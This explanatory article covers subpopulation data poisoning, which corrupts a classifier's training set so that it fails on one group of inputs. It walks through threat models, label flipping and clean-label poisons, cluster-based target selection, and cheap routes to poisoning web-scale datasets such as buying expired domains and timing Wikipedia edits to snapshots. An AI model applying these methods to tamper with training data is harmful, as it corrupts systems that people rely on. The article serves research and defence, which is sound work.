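# Subpopulation attacks in machine learning: poisoning a model against a group of related inputs

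## What is data poisoning, and what can an attacker aim at?

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters examples in a machine-learning model's training set so that the model makes mistakes the attacker has chosen. A subpopulation attack is data poisoning aimed at a whole group of related inputs, such as all views of one car or all photographs of one bird species. The poisoned model fails on that group and works normally on other inputs.

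Suppose an attacker wants the vision software of a self-driving car to read a certain stop sign as a speed-limit sign. Cars will see the sign from many distances and angles, in different light and against different backgrounds. The attacker can photograph the sign a few times beforehand but cannot know which images the cars will capture, so the poison has to work on images that have not been taken yet. The OECD's AI Policy Navigator, an online catalogue of policy documents, mentions stop signs misread as speed-limit signs among the real-world failures of machine learning, though not as a result of poisoning.

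### How a classifier learns

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Its output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, of which a modern network has millions or more. Training starts from $n$ examples, each a pair of an input $x_i$ and a label $y_i$, and looks for parameter values $\theta$ that make the average loss small:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

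Here $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's output, a probability for each class, and the loss $\ell$ grows as the output gets further from the label. The usual choice of loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the labelled class. If a photograph is labelled "stop" and the model gives that class a probability of 0.99, the loss is about 0.01. If the same photograph is instead labelled "speed limit" and the model gives that class a probability of 0.01, the loss is about 4.6.

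To lower the loss, the training algorithm computes its gradient, the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest, and takes a small step the opposite way. In practice it uses a random batch $B$ of examples for each step:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{old}}-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L_B(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The gradient of a batch is the average of its examples' gradients, so each example pulls the parameters towards values that fit its own label. The training procedure treats planted and clean examples the same way, so an attacker can poison the model through this effect alone.

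Training can start from random parameters or from a model already trained on a larger dataset. Starting from a trained model is called transfer learning, and the developer may then adjust all the layers of the network (fine-tuning) or only the last one. This choice affects how many poisoned examples an attacker needs. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) needed one poisoned example to change one prediction when only the last layer was retrained, and about fifty when the whole network was.

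### How outsiders reach the training set

Large training sets come from sources that no developer can check one by one. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-2 on web pages linked from the social media site Reddit, where at least three users had interacted with each link. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* that anyone with a few Reddit accounts could have added text to the training set.

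*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to poison such datasets and estimates the cost of one. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can choose which pictures later users receive from it. For 60 US dollars, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images. For 1,000 dollars, the share ranged from 0.02 to 0.79 per cent across the ten datasets examined. The buyer cannot edit the captions but can use them to choose domains. An attacker could create wrongly labelled examples by finding addresses with captions about speed limits and serving pictures of stop signs there.

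The other route is to poison a dataset that copies a site at intervals. Wikipedia editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the site's snapshots copy articles in a documented order, so an attacker can predict to the minute when an article will be copied. An edit made just before then stays in the snapshot even if an editor reverts it right afterwards.

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a dataset of this kind. Documented cases involve systems that keep learning from what users send them. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) lists Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the company took down within a day of its release in 2016, and mass mailings meant to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. It also lists an incident at VirusTotal, a service that classifies malicious software. Someone submitted many similar but not identical samples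 of one ransomware family so that the service would misclassify the family. This case is the closest to a subpopulation attack because it targeted a family of related files.

### What the attacker knows and controls

Security researchers define an attacker with a threat model, a description of what the attacker knows and can change. NIST distinguishes three levels of knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the architecture (the arrangement of the network's layers) and the training settings. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and can at most send queries to the trained model. Gray-box attackers fall in between, and most research on subpopulation attacks is about them.

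The attacker in the study by Jagielski and colleagues can add examples to the training set, with labels of his choice, but cannot edit or remove other people's examples. He never sees the victim's data or parameters. He has an auxiliary dataset, which is a separate collection drawn from the same distribution as the victim's data, and he knows the loss function and, in all but one set of experiments, the architecture. In the road-sign example, the auxiliary dataset would be traffic photographs much like those the car's developer uses. The researchers thought it reasonable to assume the attacker has such a dataset because so many datasets are public, but the assumption is less reasonable when a firm trains on images from its own cameras.

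In *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) assume a different attacker, who knows the victim's training set and may alter a small part of it, usually less than 1 per cent, but must leave the labels correct.

Neither attacker can watch the victim's training run. A poison's effect shows only after a model has trained on it, so an attacker who wants to design poisons carefully trains a surrogate for the victim's model, tunes the poisons on the surrogate, and hopes the effect carries over. In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues gave the surrogate the same architecture as the victim's model, which favors the attacker. In separate tests, they built the poisons on one architecture and used them against victim models with a different architecture.

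### Wrong labels and altered pixels

A mislabelled poison is a training example with a wrong label, such as a photograph of a stop sign labelled "speed limit". An attacker can make one without any calculation, and the method works on text and tables as well as pictures. However, a reviewer who looks at the photograph can see the mistake. In many systems, the attacker also cannot control the labels. For example, antivirus programs often label collections of malicious software.

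A clean-label poison avoids both difficulties. The attacker takes a photograph of a speed-limit sign, correctly labelled "speed limit", and changes its pixels slightly so that training on it also moves the model towards reading the stop sign as a speed-limit sign. Shafahi and colleagues, who introduced the term "clean-label", noted that an attacker could leave such images on the web and wait for a program to collect them as training data.

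The changes have to be small, and researchers usually enforce this with a per-pixel bound. If $\delta$ is the list of changes to an image, the condition is

$$\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

which means that no single colour value may move by more than $\epsilon$. Chen and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 16 for small images and to 8 for larger ones. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a red value of 200 could then end up anywhere between 184 and 216 in a small image. The bound limits each value separately and not the total, so all 3,072 colour values of an image of 32 by 32 pixels may change at once. It is a convenient substitute for invisibility, and not a test of whether a person would notice. Mislabelled poisons need no such limit, and Jagielski and colleagues asked only that the pixel values of theirs remain valid.

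### Four aims

Poisoning attacks also differ in which inputs the attacker wants the finished model to fail on. The last column of the table is about test time, when the model is in use.

| Aim | Inputs harmed | In the road-sign example | Does the attacker alter inputs at test time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | All inputs | The car misreads signs of every kind | No |
| Targeted | Specified inputs | The car misreads one particular photograph of the stop sign | No |
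| Backdoor | Any input with an added trigger | The car misreads signs that carry a certain sticker | Yes |
| Subpopulation | A natural group of inputs | The car misreads the stop sign from any angle and in any light | No |

An availability attack makes the model useless in general. Early attacks on spam filters used spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail, so that a filter trained on it began to reject good messages. The damage shows up in ordinary accuracy figures. Jagielski and colleagues say that such an attacker typically has to control 10 or 20 per cent of the training data.

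Targeted attacks are much harder to notice because they barely change overall accuracy. They suit a target that will reappear unchanged, such as a file, but a stop sign looks different depending on where the car is. Most earlier clean-label studies designed the poison around a single image and tested it on that same image, so their successes are weak evidence that an attack would work when a car approaches the sign from another direction.

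In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a trigger, a pattern that the model learns to associate with a class. The lecture notes *Poisoning attacks* (Severi and Oprea, 2021) describe how Gu and colleagues did this in 2017 by adding small shapes to images of US street signs. The trigger works on any sign, but someone has to attach it to the actual sign, where others can see it and remove it. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only ones that require control of both the training data and the test data.

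A subpopulation attack makes the model fail on unmodified inputs from the chosen group, so the attacker doesn't need to add a sticker or do anything else after training. Jagielski and colleagues place it between targeted and availability attacks, because it becomes a targeted attack when the group is a single input and an availability attack when the group includes all inputs.

The line between subpopulation attacks and targeted attacks is blurry. *Fragile Giants* (2024), a study of how susceptible different models are, distinguishes the two by what the attacker knows. A targeted attacker has the exact list of inputs, while a subpopulation attacker aims at a distribution from which new inputs will come. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that its own experiments could technically count as targeted attacks because they define each group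 as a fixed set of points. NIST discusses subpopulation attacks under targeted poisoning. Chen and colleagues reserve the word "subpopulation" for groups of several objects, such as the birds of one species, and treat one object under changing conditions as a separate problem. By their usage, all stop signs of an old design would be a subpopulation, but the stop sign on one street corner would not. The two problems are worth studying together because in both, the attacker has a few samples and needs the attack to affect the remaining inputs as well.

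### Where the idea came from, and the data behind it

NIST dates the first known data poisoning attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for recognising computer worms. The idea of targeting a group came later. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, a short 2019 workshop paper by Jagielski, Hand and Oprea, focused on finance, where datasets are very large and consumers differ widely, so a model's accuracy on one kind of customer may have little to do with its accuracy on another. The longer 2020 study with the same title extended the attack to images and text, and appeared at the security conference ACM CCS in 2021.

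Other work from the same period targeted single objects. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) presented a clean-label attack that worked on unseen images of a target car, and claimed to be the first attempt of its kind. Chen and colleagues also claim a first in a study that appeared in December 2024. Their claim is best taken to mean the first systematic study of how such attacks carry over to new viewpoints, backgrounds and lighting. They also tested their method on bird species.

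Most of the experiments draw on six datasets:

- CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.
- UTKFace is a collection of photographs of faces with annotations for age, gender and race. The task is to predict gender.
- UCI Adult has about 48,800 rows of demographic information, from which a model predicts whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year.
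- IMDB reviews consists of 50,000 film reviews, which a model sorts into positive and negative.
- Multi-View Car shows 20 cars, each in about 100 photographs taken through a full rotation.
- CUB-200-2011 contains photographs of 200 bird species.

A seventh dataset, ImageNet, is a much larger collection of photographs. Researchers use it to pretrain models, and they use a reduced version with 100 classes as a harder training set than CIFAR-10.

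None of these is a road-sign dataset, and the closest match to the stop sign is a car from Multi-View Car. The Multi-View Car and CUB-200-2011 bird images mostly serve as targets for models trained on CIFAR-10, so they come from outside the models' training dataset. *Bullseye Polytope* reports lower accuracy on the Multi-View Car images for this reason, even before any poisoning.

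## How is a target described as a distribution instead of a single input?

If the target is a stop sign on a street corner, its distribution covers every image of the sign that a passing car might record and gives common views more weight than rare ones. The attacker's few photographs are samples from this distribution.

Jagielski and colleagues define the target as one part of all the data a model has to handle, while Chen and colleagues start with a single object and define a distribution for it.

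### The filter function and the two kinds of damage

Jagielski and colleagues define a subpopulation as a set of inputs that are close to one another under some distance function, without specifying which function to use. The straight-line distance between two images' pixel values works poorly for photographs, because two pictures of the same car can differ in nearly every pixel. Distances between a trained network's internal representations of the pictures match visual similarity better. Research on fairness between groups of people uses a much cruder distance, which is 0 between members of the same group and 1 between members of different groups.

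If that last distance is allowed, the definition by itself excludes almost nothing, because any list of inputs qualifies as a subpopulation, even a hundred unrelated photographs. But in practice the attacker needs a group that the model can distinguish from other inputs, since otherwise the mistakes will affect those inputs too. He also needs the attack to work on group members he did not use in preparing it.

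To mark off the group, the attacker picks a filter function $\mathcal F$, which returns 1 for inputs inside the subpopulation and 0 for all others. Let $A(D)$ be the model that the learning algorithm $A$ produces from the clean training set $D$, and $A(D\cup D_p)$ the model it produces after the attacker has added the poisons $D_p$. The target damage is

$$\text{Target}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\mathbb 1\big(A(D\cup D_p)(x)\ne y\big)-\mathbb 1\big(A(D)(x)\ne y\big)\;\Big|\;\mathcal F(x)=1\Big]$$

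Here $\mathcal D$ is the distribution of natural data, and $\mathbb 1$ equals 1 when the condition in its brackets holds and 0 when it does not. An input contributes 1 if the poison turned a right answer into a wrong one, −1 if it turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 0 if it did neither. The expectation averages these values over the inputs inside the group. Collateral damage is the same average over the inputs outside it:

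$$\text{Collateral}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\mathbb 1\big(A(D\cup D_p)(x)\ne y\big)-\mathbb 1\big(A(D)(x)\ne y\big)\;\Big|\;\mathcal F(x)=0\Big]$$

Nobody can compute these averages exactly, so Jagielski and colleagues estimate them by splitting each dataset into three non-overlapping parts. The victim trains on one, the attacker builds the poisons from another, and the researchers measure the damage on the third.

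Suppose a test set contains 10,000 images, of which 100 belong to the group:

| | Images | Errors before | Errors after | Rise in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the group | 100 | 10 | 60 | 0.50 (target damage) |
| Outside the group | 9,900 | 990 | 1,089 | 0.01 (collateral damage) |
| All images | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,149 | 0.0149 |

A developer who looks only at overall accuracy sees it fall by 1.49 points, from 90 to 88.51 per cent. This fall is a weighted mean of the two kinds of damage. With $p$ for the group's share of the data, it comes to

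$$p\cdot\text{Target}+(1-p)\cdot\text{Collateral}=0.01\times0.50+0.99\times0.01=0.0149$$

Only 50 of the 149 additional errors lie inside the group. Target damage is fifty percentage points and collateral damage is only one, but the group is so small that collateral damage accounts for two thirds of the additional errors. Without collateral damage, overall accuracy would fall by just half a point.

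The formulas also cover the two extremes, targeted and availability attacks. In a targeted attack, the filter selects a single input. Provided the clean model classified that input correctly, the target damage is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. In an availability attack, the filter selects every input, so the target damage is the rise in the overall error rate, and no inputs remain for measuring collateral damage. Backdoor attacks fall outside this scale because a filter can only select unmodified natural data, and Jagielski and colleagues describe the target distribution of a backdoor attack as natural data with the trigger added.

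Target damage includes every wrong answer, so it rises if the poisoned model reads the stop sign as a yield sign, even though the attacker wanted a speed limit sign. Chen and colleagues instead report the success rate, which counts only answers in the class the attacker chose. The success rate also includes mistakes the clean model would have made anyway. These were rare in their experiments on cars, where an unpoisoned ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier, put about 1 per cent of the target images in the attacker's class. But if the clean model often gets a group wrong, the attack could account for little of a high success rate.

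An attack's success can also be measured as a yes-or-no outcome. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* counts an attack as successful once the model misclassifies at least half of the group, and excludes groups where the model already did so before the attack. The researchers had earlier required the model to misclassify every member, but under that rule a few outliers often determined how hard a group was to attack.

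### Two ways to draw the group

The attacker needs some way to compute the filter. Jagielski and colleagues propose two, which they call FeatureMatch and ClusterMatch.

FeatureMatch relies on annotations, meaning information about each example besides its label. The attacker chooses a combination of annotation values, and the filter returns 1 for the examples that match it exactly. For the UTKFace photographs, the researchers combined five categories of race with four age bands (15 to 30, 30 to 45, 45 to 60, and over 60), which makes 20 possible groups. For the census-like rows of UCI Adult, they combined education, race and gender, and dropped groups with fewer than 10 or more than 100 members. An attacker could also write his own annotations, such as the colour of every car in CIFAR-10. The approach also applies to text, where a filter might select every sentence that contains a certain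 word. Jagielski and colleagues put Schuster and colleagues' attack on machine translation in this category because it targeted all translations containing a chosen word.

The UTKFace models take only pixels as input, while the attacker selects people by their recorded age and race. This goes beyond the formal definition, in which the filter uses only the model's input. The difference matters little to the attack, because the filter isn't used after the model is deployed. The attacker uses it to collect examples for the poison, and the researchers use it to identify which test images belong to the subpopulation.

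FeatureMatch allows an attacker to choose a group that matters to him, but the model may not treat that group as a unit. ClusterMatch starts from the groups that a model has already formed:

1. The attacker trains a surrogate model on his auxiliary dataset.
2. He passes every auxiliary example through the surrogate and records the values in one of its layers. These values are the network's representation of the example. On CIFAR-10 the last layer gave the most vulnerable clusters, so the researchers used it from then on.
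3. He shortens each representation to 10 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA). This method finds the directions in which the representations vary most and keeps only each example's position along them.
4. He sorts the shortened representations into 100 clusters with the k-means algorithm. It sets up 100 centres, assigns each example to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its examples, and repeats the last two operations until the clusters settle.
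5. He chooses one cluster as the target.

For a new input $x$, the filter is

$$\mathcal F(x)=\mathbb 1\Big(\arg\min_{j}\|g(x)-\mu_j\|=j^*\Big)$$

where $g(x)$ is the shortened representation, $\mu_j$ is the centre of cluster $j$, and $j^*$ is the chosen cluster. In words, the input belongs to the group if the chosen centre is the nearest.

In the experiments by Jagielski and colleagues, the attacker divided 25,000 CIFAR-10 images into 100 clusters, an average of 250 images each. The 10,000 test images average about 100 per cluster, the size of the group in the worked example. The researchers also tried 50, 200 and 400 clusters and found little difference in how well the attack worked. But large clusters make the damage visible in overall accuracy, and small ones limit the number of victims. With 400 clusters, some had no test images, so the researchers could not measure target damage for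 them.

The clusters do not always correspond to a category a person would name. One UTKFace cluster consisted mostly of older white men. Another mixed bearded men with men of darker skin, and possibly some white men in dim light. This limits an attacker who has a particular victim in mind. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that someone who wants to disrupt a self-driving car could use ClusterMatch to find the street signs that are easiest to attack. That would help an attacker who doesn't care which signs are affected, but there may be no cluster that contains images of the stop sign on one particular corner and little else. Clusters were usually easier to attack than annotated groups in their experiments, so the attacker has to weigh how much damage the attack does against how precisely they can choose its target.

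A cluster also depends on the network used to represent the images. Another surrogate model will represent the same images differently and may place two neighbours in separate clusters. The attacker therefore defines the group using their own model and hopes that the victim's model has learned a similar grouping.

### Expected loss over one object's views

Chen and colleagues do not use a filter. They write $\mathcal V_t$ for the distribution of real-world variations of a target object $t$, such as a sports car from all possible viewpoints. The attacker wants to choose changes $\Delta$ to the training images, within the per-pixel bound $\epsilon$, that solve

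$$\min_{\|\Delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{x^t\sim\mathcal V_t}\Big[\ell\big(f_{\theta'}(x^t),\,y_{\text{adv}}\big)\Big]\quad\text{where}\quad\theta'=\arg\min_\theta\;\mathcal L\big(f_\theta,\,S'(\Delta),\,\mathcal A\big)$$

The attacker wants the model to output the wrong class $y_{\text{adv}}$. The right-hand part of the formula describes the victim, who trains on the poisoned set $S'(\Delta)$, possibly with random flips and crops $\mathcal A$ of the images, and obtains the parameters $\theta'$. The left-hand part describes the attacker, who wants those parameters to give a low average loss for $y_{\text{adv}}$ across views of the object. The formula for a single-image attack has no expectation, and $x^t$ is one fixed photograph. The attacker cannot solve either problem exactly, because each trial value of $\Delta$ would require a complete training run, so practical attacks use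 approximations.

The expected loss is also only a substitute for the success rate, which is what the attacker cares about. If the poisoned model gives the wrong class a probability of 0.6 on each of three views of the car, all three attacks succeed, and the average loss is 0.51. If the probabilities are 0.99, 0.99 and 0.3, the average loss falls to 0.41, but the model may still classify the third view correctly. Lowering the average loss can therefore reduce the number of successful attacks, so the researchers optimise the loss but report the success rate.

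Since no one can photograph every possible view, Chen and colleagues replace $\mathcal V_t$ with a finite collection of $M$ images of the object. They give the attacker $m$ of these, the known members, and hold out the other $M-m$, the unseen members. They make $M$ much larger than $m$, reasoning that the attacker needs resources to collect samples. They need the split because success on a known view is weak evidence of success on others. They tested Witches' Brew, an earlier clean-label attack for single images, by giving it one view of a car, and it worked mainly when the range of test angles included that view.

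Their definition of success counts known and unseen members together, which makes the attack look slightly more effective than it is on unseen members. Suppose an attacker holds 10 of 100 images, and the poisoned model misclassifies all 10 and 60 of the other 90. The success rate is 70 per cent overall but 67 per cent on unseen members. The gap is small when the attacker holds few of the images. If the attacker held half of them, the overall rate could be 70 per cent even if the rate on the unseen half were only 40 per cent.

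The difference between the unseen members and the known ones also matters. Neighbouring pictures in Multi-View Car are less than four degrees apart. An attacker with five evenly spaced views would have a known view within about 36 degrees of every unseen one. The car's rotation is also only one kind of variation. To vary background and lighting, Chen and colleagues made their own dataset of a cup, a computer mouse, a tripod, a laptop and a keyboard.

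The formula assumes that the attacker's samples come independently from the same distribution as the test images. Photos of a stop sign taken on one sunny afternoon do not meet this assumption, because they include no rain or darkness. Tests that split one dataset at random cannot measure how much this mismatch would weaken the attack.

A subpopulation defined by a filter is part of the data on which the developer measures overall accuracy, so damage to it lowers that accuracy unless the model improves elsewhere. But the distribution $\mathcal V_t$ can lie outside that data, as it does for the Multi-View Car targets. A model could misclassify every view of such a car with no change in its CIFAR-10 accuracy.

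This also makes it harder to compare how much poison the attacks need. The poisoning rate is the number of poisons divided by the number of group members in the training set. For a car with no photographs in the training set, the divisor is zero, so Chen and colleagues give their poisoning budget as a share of the whole training set. CIFAR-10's other cars counteract their attack, but there are no correctly labelled pictures of the target itself to do so. In Jagielski and colleagues' experiments, the training set did contain clean members of the group, which made the model more likely to give the right answer.

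### From one car to a demographic group

Target distributions can be tight or loose. Views of one car form a tight distribution because only the camera's position changes. All of the views have the same true label, "automobile".

Birds of one species are more varied. They share plumage but are different individuals in different poses, and the attack has to work on birds the attacker has never photographed. All of them still have the same true label, "bird". In the first version of their paper, Chen and colleagues chose targets from the 20 species that the clean CIFAR-10 model classified most accurately, because it could not recognise all 200. Their bird results therefore cover species that a small classifier already handles well.

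A demographic group is looser still. Two people with the same recorded race and age band may look no more alike than two people from different groups, and their true labels can differ. In UTKFace the model predicts gender, and a group defined by race and age contains both men and women. This limits the damage an attacker can do by giving every poison the same label, as in the attack of Jagielski and colleagues. Suppose 60 of a group's 100 members are men, and the clean model classifies everyone correctly. An attacker who labels every poison "woman" could at best make the model answer "woman" for the entire group. The model would be wrong about the 60 men and right about the 40 women, so the target damage would be 0.60. For views of one car, the same degree of control would give a target damage of 1.

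Chen and colleagues began using the word "subpopulation" in their narrow sense only in the second version of their paper. The first version applies it to both the car views and the bird species. The broader usage is correct under Jagielski and colleagues' definition, because views of one car are close to each other by any sensible distance between representations.

The word used for a target affects how readers interpret a result. An attack on a car has to carry over to new angles of the same object, while an attack on a bird species has to carry over to new birds, which is harder. In the first version, the success rate was lower for birds than for cars with all four networks in the main comparison. If only the car results supported the claim that "the attack succeeds on unseen members of a subpopulation", readers would expect too much success on birds and far too much on groups of people.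 Calling all of these target distributions, and naming the kind of variation each time, avoids this confusion.

### Cases near the boundary

Some attacks meet part of the description. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) made a CIFAR-10 model classify green cars as birds. In federated learning, many participants, such as smartphones, train copies of a model on their own data, and a central server averages their updates. The researchers called their attack a semantic backdoor because its trigger was a feature of the scene, so no one had to alter the image. Green cars are a subpopulation under the filter definition.

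Jagielski and colleagues wrote that this attack targeted a specific set of images and was not tested on held-out green cars. The paper by Bagdasaryan and colleagues does describe such a test, although a very small one. CIFAR-10 contains 30 green cars. The attacker trained on 27 of them, and the researchers measured success on 1,000 randomly rotated and cropped versions of the other three. If the attack failed on one of those three cars, about a third of the test images could fail with it. The test is weak evidence that the attack would work on green cars in general, but the attack was not confined to its training images.

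Other features of the experiment also made it easier than the usual subpopulation attack. The attacker held nine tenths of the known green cars in the dataset, whereas Chen and colleagues give their attacker a small share. No other participant had any green cars, so none supplied correctly labelled ones. Bagdasaryan and colleagues report that the attack also works if others have images with similar features, but the backdoor does not last as long. Besides poisoning data, the attacker trained a malicious model and scaled up its weights so that it would still have an effect after the server's averaging. When he had a single round and poisoned only the training data, the attack failed to install the backdoor. Green cars are thus a good example of a target subpopulation, but the successful attack on them was not ordinary data poisoning.

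The same paper mentions a feature that could not occur without the attacker, such as special glasses that only he owns. A filter for these glasses would select nothing from natural data. The attacker would have to bring them to the scene, as with a sticker on a stop sign, so this is closer to an ordinary backdoor. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026), a later study of federated learning, uses image-editing software to add features such as black sunglasses to pictures of people. It builds the training and test images from separate photographs, so it tests the attack on unseen images. But the software has altered each of these images, so they are not a natural subpopulation.

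Koh and Liang attacked a model's predictions on 30 photographs of a dog that one of them owned. According to Jagielski and colleagues, one poisoned training image changed the model's answer on about half of the photographs. Koh and Liang used the same 30 photographs to build the poison and to test it, so this was a targeted attack on 30 inputs, even though the photographs look like samples from a target distribution of all pictures of that dog. If they had built the poison with 10 photographs and tested it on the other 20, the experiment would have tested an attack on that distribution.

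An attack on inputs from a single cluster is still targeted if its success is measured on those same inputs. Jagielski and colleagues ran such an attack on 30 dog pictures from one ClusterMatch group, and found that sets chosen this way were easier to attack than random ones. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* presents a less obvious case. Its attacks keep adding poisons until the model misclassifies half of the group's members in the test set, so those members determine when the attack stops even though they are not in the training data. This stopping rule is a reasonable way to measure how many poisons a group requires, but it is a poor test of whether an attacker who cannot see the test set would succeed.

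An attacker can also aim at a distribution without touching the training data. Suppose he designs a pattern for a sticker, and tries it on a finished model under thousands of random rotations, sizes and brightness levels until the model misreads the sign in most of them. His objective is

$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(\tau(x+\delta)),\,y_{\text{adv}}\big)\Big]$$

where $\delta$ is the pattern and $\tau$ is a random transformation. This resembles the objective of Chen and colleagues, since both average a loss over many views. But here the parameters $\theta$ are fixed and the attacker changes the object, while in poisoning the object stays as it is and the parameters change. Bagdasaryan and colleagues illustrate the difference with an attacker who wants cars to read a certain advertisement as a stop sign. To do this at test time, he would have to alter hundreds of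 billboards visibly. With a backdoor in the model, he would not have to alter any.

Random transformations may be a poor substitute for real views. Chen and colleagues applied digital transformations to the attacker's known images while building the poison, hoping it would work on more views, but the success rate fell. They think the poison was partly wasted on variations that never occur in real photographs. The finding comes from one attack method, but it is a reason for caution about the green-car test, whose 1,000 images were rotated and cropped copies of three photographs.

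## What happens when mislabelled members of the group are added to the training data?

Once an attacker has chosen a group, the simplest way to poison the model against it is to add mislabelled members of the group to the training data. Researchers call this label flipping.

Label flipping is the main attack Jagielski and colleagues tested. The attacker draws members of the chosen group from an auxiliary dataset, gives them all the same wrong label, and adds them to the victim's training set. The researchers measured the target and collateral damage on test examples the attacker never saw.

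For CIFAR-10, the victim and the attacker each had 25,000 images, and the researchers tested on the standard 10,000 test images. They removed photographs of children under 15 from UTKFace, which left 7,000 for the victim, 7,000 for the attacker and 6,054 for testing. The victim and the attacker each had 12,500 film reviews.

### How much poison the attacker adds

Jagielski and colleagues used poisoning rates of 0.5, 1 and 2, relative to the group's size in the training set. For a group of 144 images in a CIFAR-10 training set of 25,000, these work out as follows:

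| Poisoning rate | Poisons added | Share of the group's examples with the wrong label | Poisons relative to the clean training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 72 | One third | 0.29% |
| 1 | 144 | One half | 0.58% |
| 2 | 288 | Two thirds | 1.15% |

Some groups lost accuracy at a poisoning rate of 0.5, and none fell to zero accuracy at a rate of 2. The models were therefore not taking a majority vote among the group's training examples. Under such a vote, a rate of 0.5 would have no effect, and a rate of 2 would make the model misclassify the whole group.

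At a rate of 2, wrong labels outnumber right ones two to one within the group, but a developer who checked training images at random would find only about one poison in every 88. Each poison is also a natural member of the group, so the picture itself does not look unusual.

In the later study *Fragile Giants*, the attacker changes the labels of examples already in the training set. This takes fewer wrong labels than adding examples, because each change also removes a correct label. In a group with 144 members, producing a tie takes 72 changed labels or 144 added mislabelled examples.

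### Damage to the worst groups

Jagielski and colleagues trained a small image network on CIFAR-10 from scratch. They also used BERT, a pretrained language model, and VGG-16, a larger image network pretrained on ImageNet. They fine-tuned all of VGG-16 for CIFAR-10, and for UTKFace they retrained either its last layer or the whole network. For UCI Adult, they trained a network with one hidden layer.

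The table shows the target damage from ClusterMatch at a poisoning rate of 2. It gives figures from two versions of the paper because two results differ greatly between them. The averages and group sizes come from the 2020 version.

| Dataset and model | Worst group, 2021 version | Worst group, 2020 version | Mean of worst 5 | Mean of worst 10 | Mean size of worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
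| CIFAR-10, small network | 53.5% | 22.8% | 16.5% | 12.2% | 127 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16, all layers | 74.2% | 74.2% | 62.7% | 51.1% | 144 |
| UTKFace, VGG-16, last layer | 55.6% | 55.6% | 33.5% | 29.4% | 40 |
| UCI Adult, one hidden layer | 66.7% | 66.7% | 36.7% | 22.4% | 48 |
| IMDB, BERT, all layers | 50.6% | 34.6% | 24.9% | 20.5% | 82 |

The attack has the strongest effect on the fine-tuned VGG-16, whose accuracy on the worst-hit group fell from 100% to about 25%. Its ten worst-hit groups lost half their accuracy on average, so the effect is not limited to one group. For UCI Adult, however, the average loss over ten groups is only a third of the loss for the worst-hit group.

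The result for the small CIFAR-10 network more than doubled between versions with the same dataset and type of attack, so the damage may depend heavily on how the victim trains the model. For BERT, the 2020 version covered only a sample of the clusters because training took a long time, and a small sample can miss the most vulnerable ones.

The effect of adding more poison differed between models. For the fine-tuned VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, average damage over the five worst groups rose from 29.4 per cent at a rate of 0.5 to 61.6 per cent at 1, and then barely moved, so an attacker would gain almost nothing from the second 144 poisons. On the face model with only its last layer retrained, damage rose only from 9.4 per cent at a rate of 0.5 to 13.2 per cent at 1, but then reached 33.5 per cent at 2.

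The paper's introduction reports that 126 poisons were enough to produce a 74 per cent error rate on one CIFAR-10 group. The results table gives the worst group a mean size of 144 across the three poisoning rates, which means about 144 poisons at a rate of 1 and 288 at a rate of 2. The table is the better guide to how many poisons the attack needs. The worst group can differ between rates, so 126 may be the size of the worst group at a rate of 1.

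The 2020 version contains a mistake in its results for the face model with all layers fine-tuned. At a rate of 2, the table lists a target damage of 45.5 per cent for the worst group, but it also lists that group's accuracy after poisoning as 100 per cent. Target damage is the accuracy the group has lost, so the two figures cannot both be correct. The accuracy column may contain figures from before the attack.

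### What choosing the worst groups does to the figures

The researchers attacked many clusters, measured the damage on the test set, and reported the groups with the most damage. A real attacker cannot choose a target this way because he has no access to the test set or the victim's model. He can test the attack on surrogate models and pick the cluster it damages most, but a different cluster may be the most vulnerable in the victim's model. If he wants to harm a particular group, he cannot switch to a more vulnerable one.

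The largest of many measurements also tends to be higher than the true value. The worst UTKFace group had about 40 members in the training set, which suggests about 35 in the test set. Suppose the poison gave each person in all 100 clusters the same 20 per cent chance of becoming misclassified. With 35 test images per cluster, the highest measured damage would reach 37 per cent or more by chance alone about three times out of four. Averages over five or ten groups are less inflated, but the researchers still picked those groups for their high damage.

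Other experiments in the same paper suggest how large the effect is. In the tests of defences, the most damaged face group lost 48 per cent without any defence, compared with 55.6 per cent in the main results for the same model and poisoning rate. In the tests of optimised poisons, which used ten face groups not selected as the worst, label flipping at a rate of 2 caused average damage of 12.2 per cent, less than half the average for the ten worst. That is probably closer to what an attacker could expect from a group chosen for other reasons, although ten groups are too few for a precise estimate.

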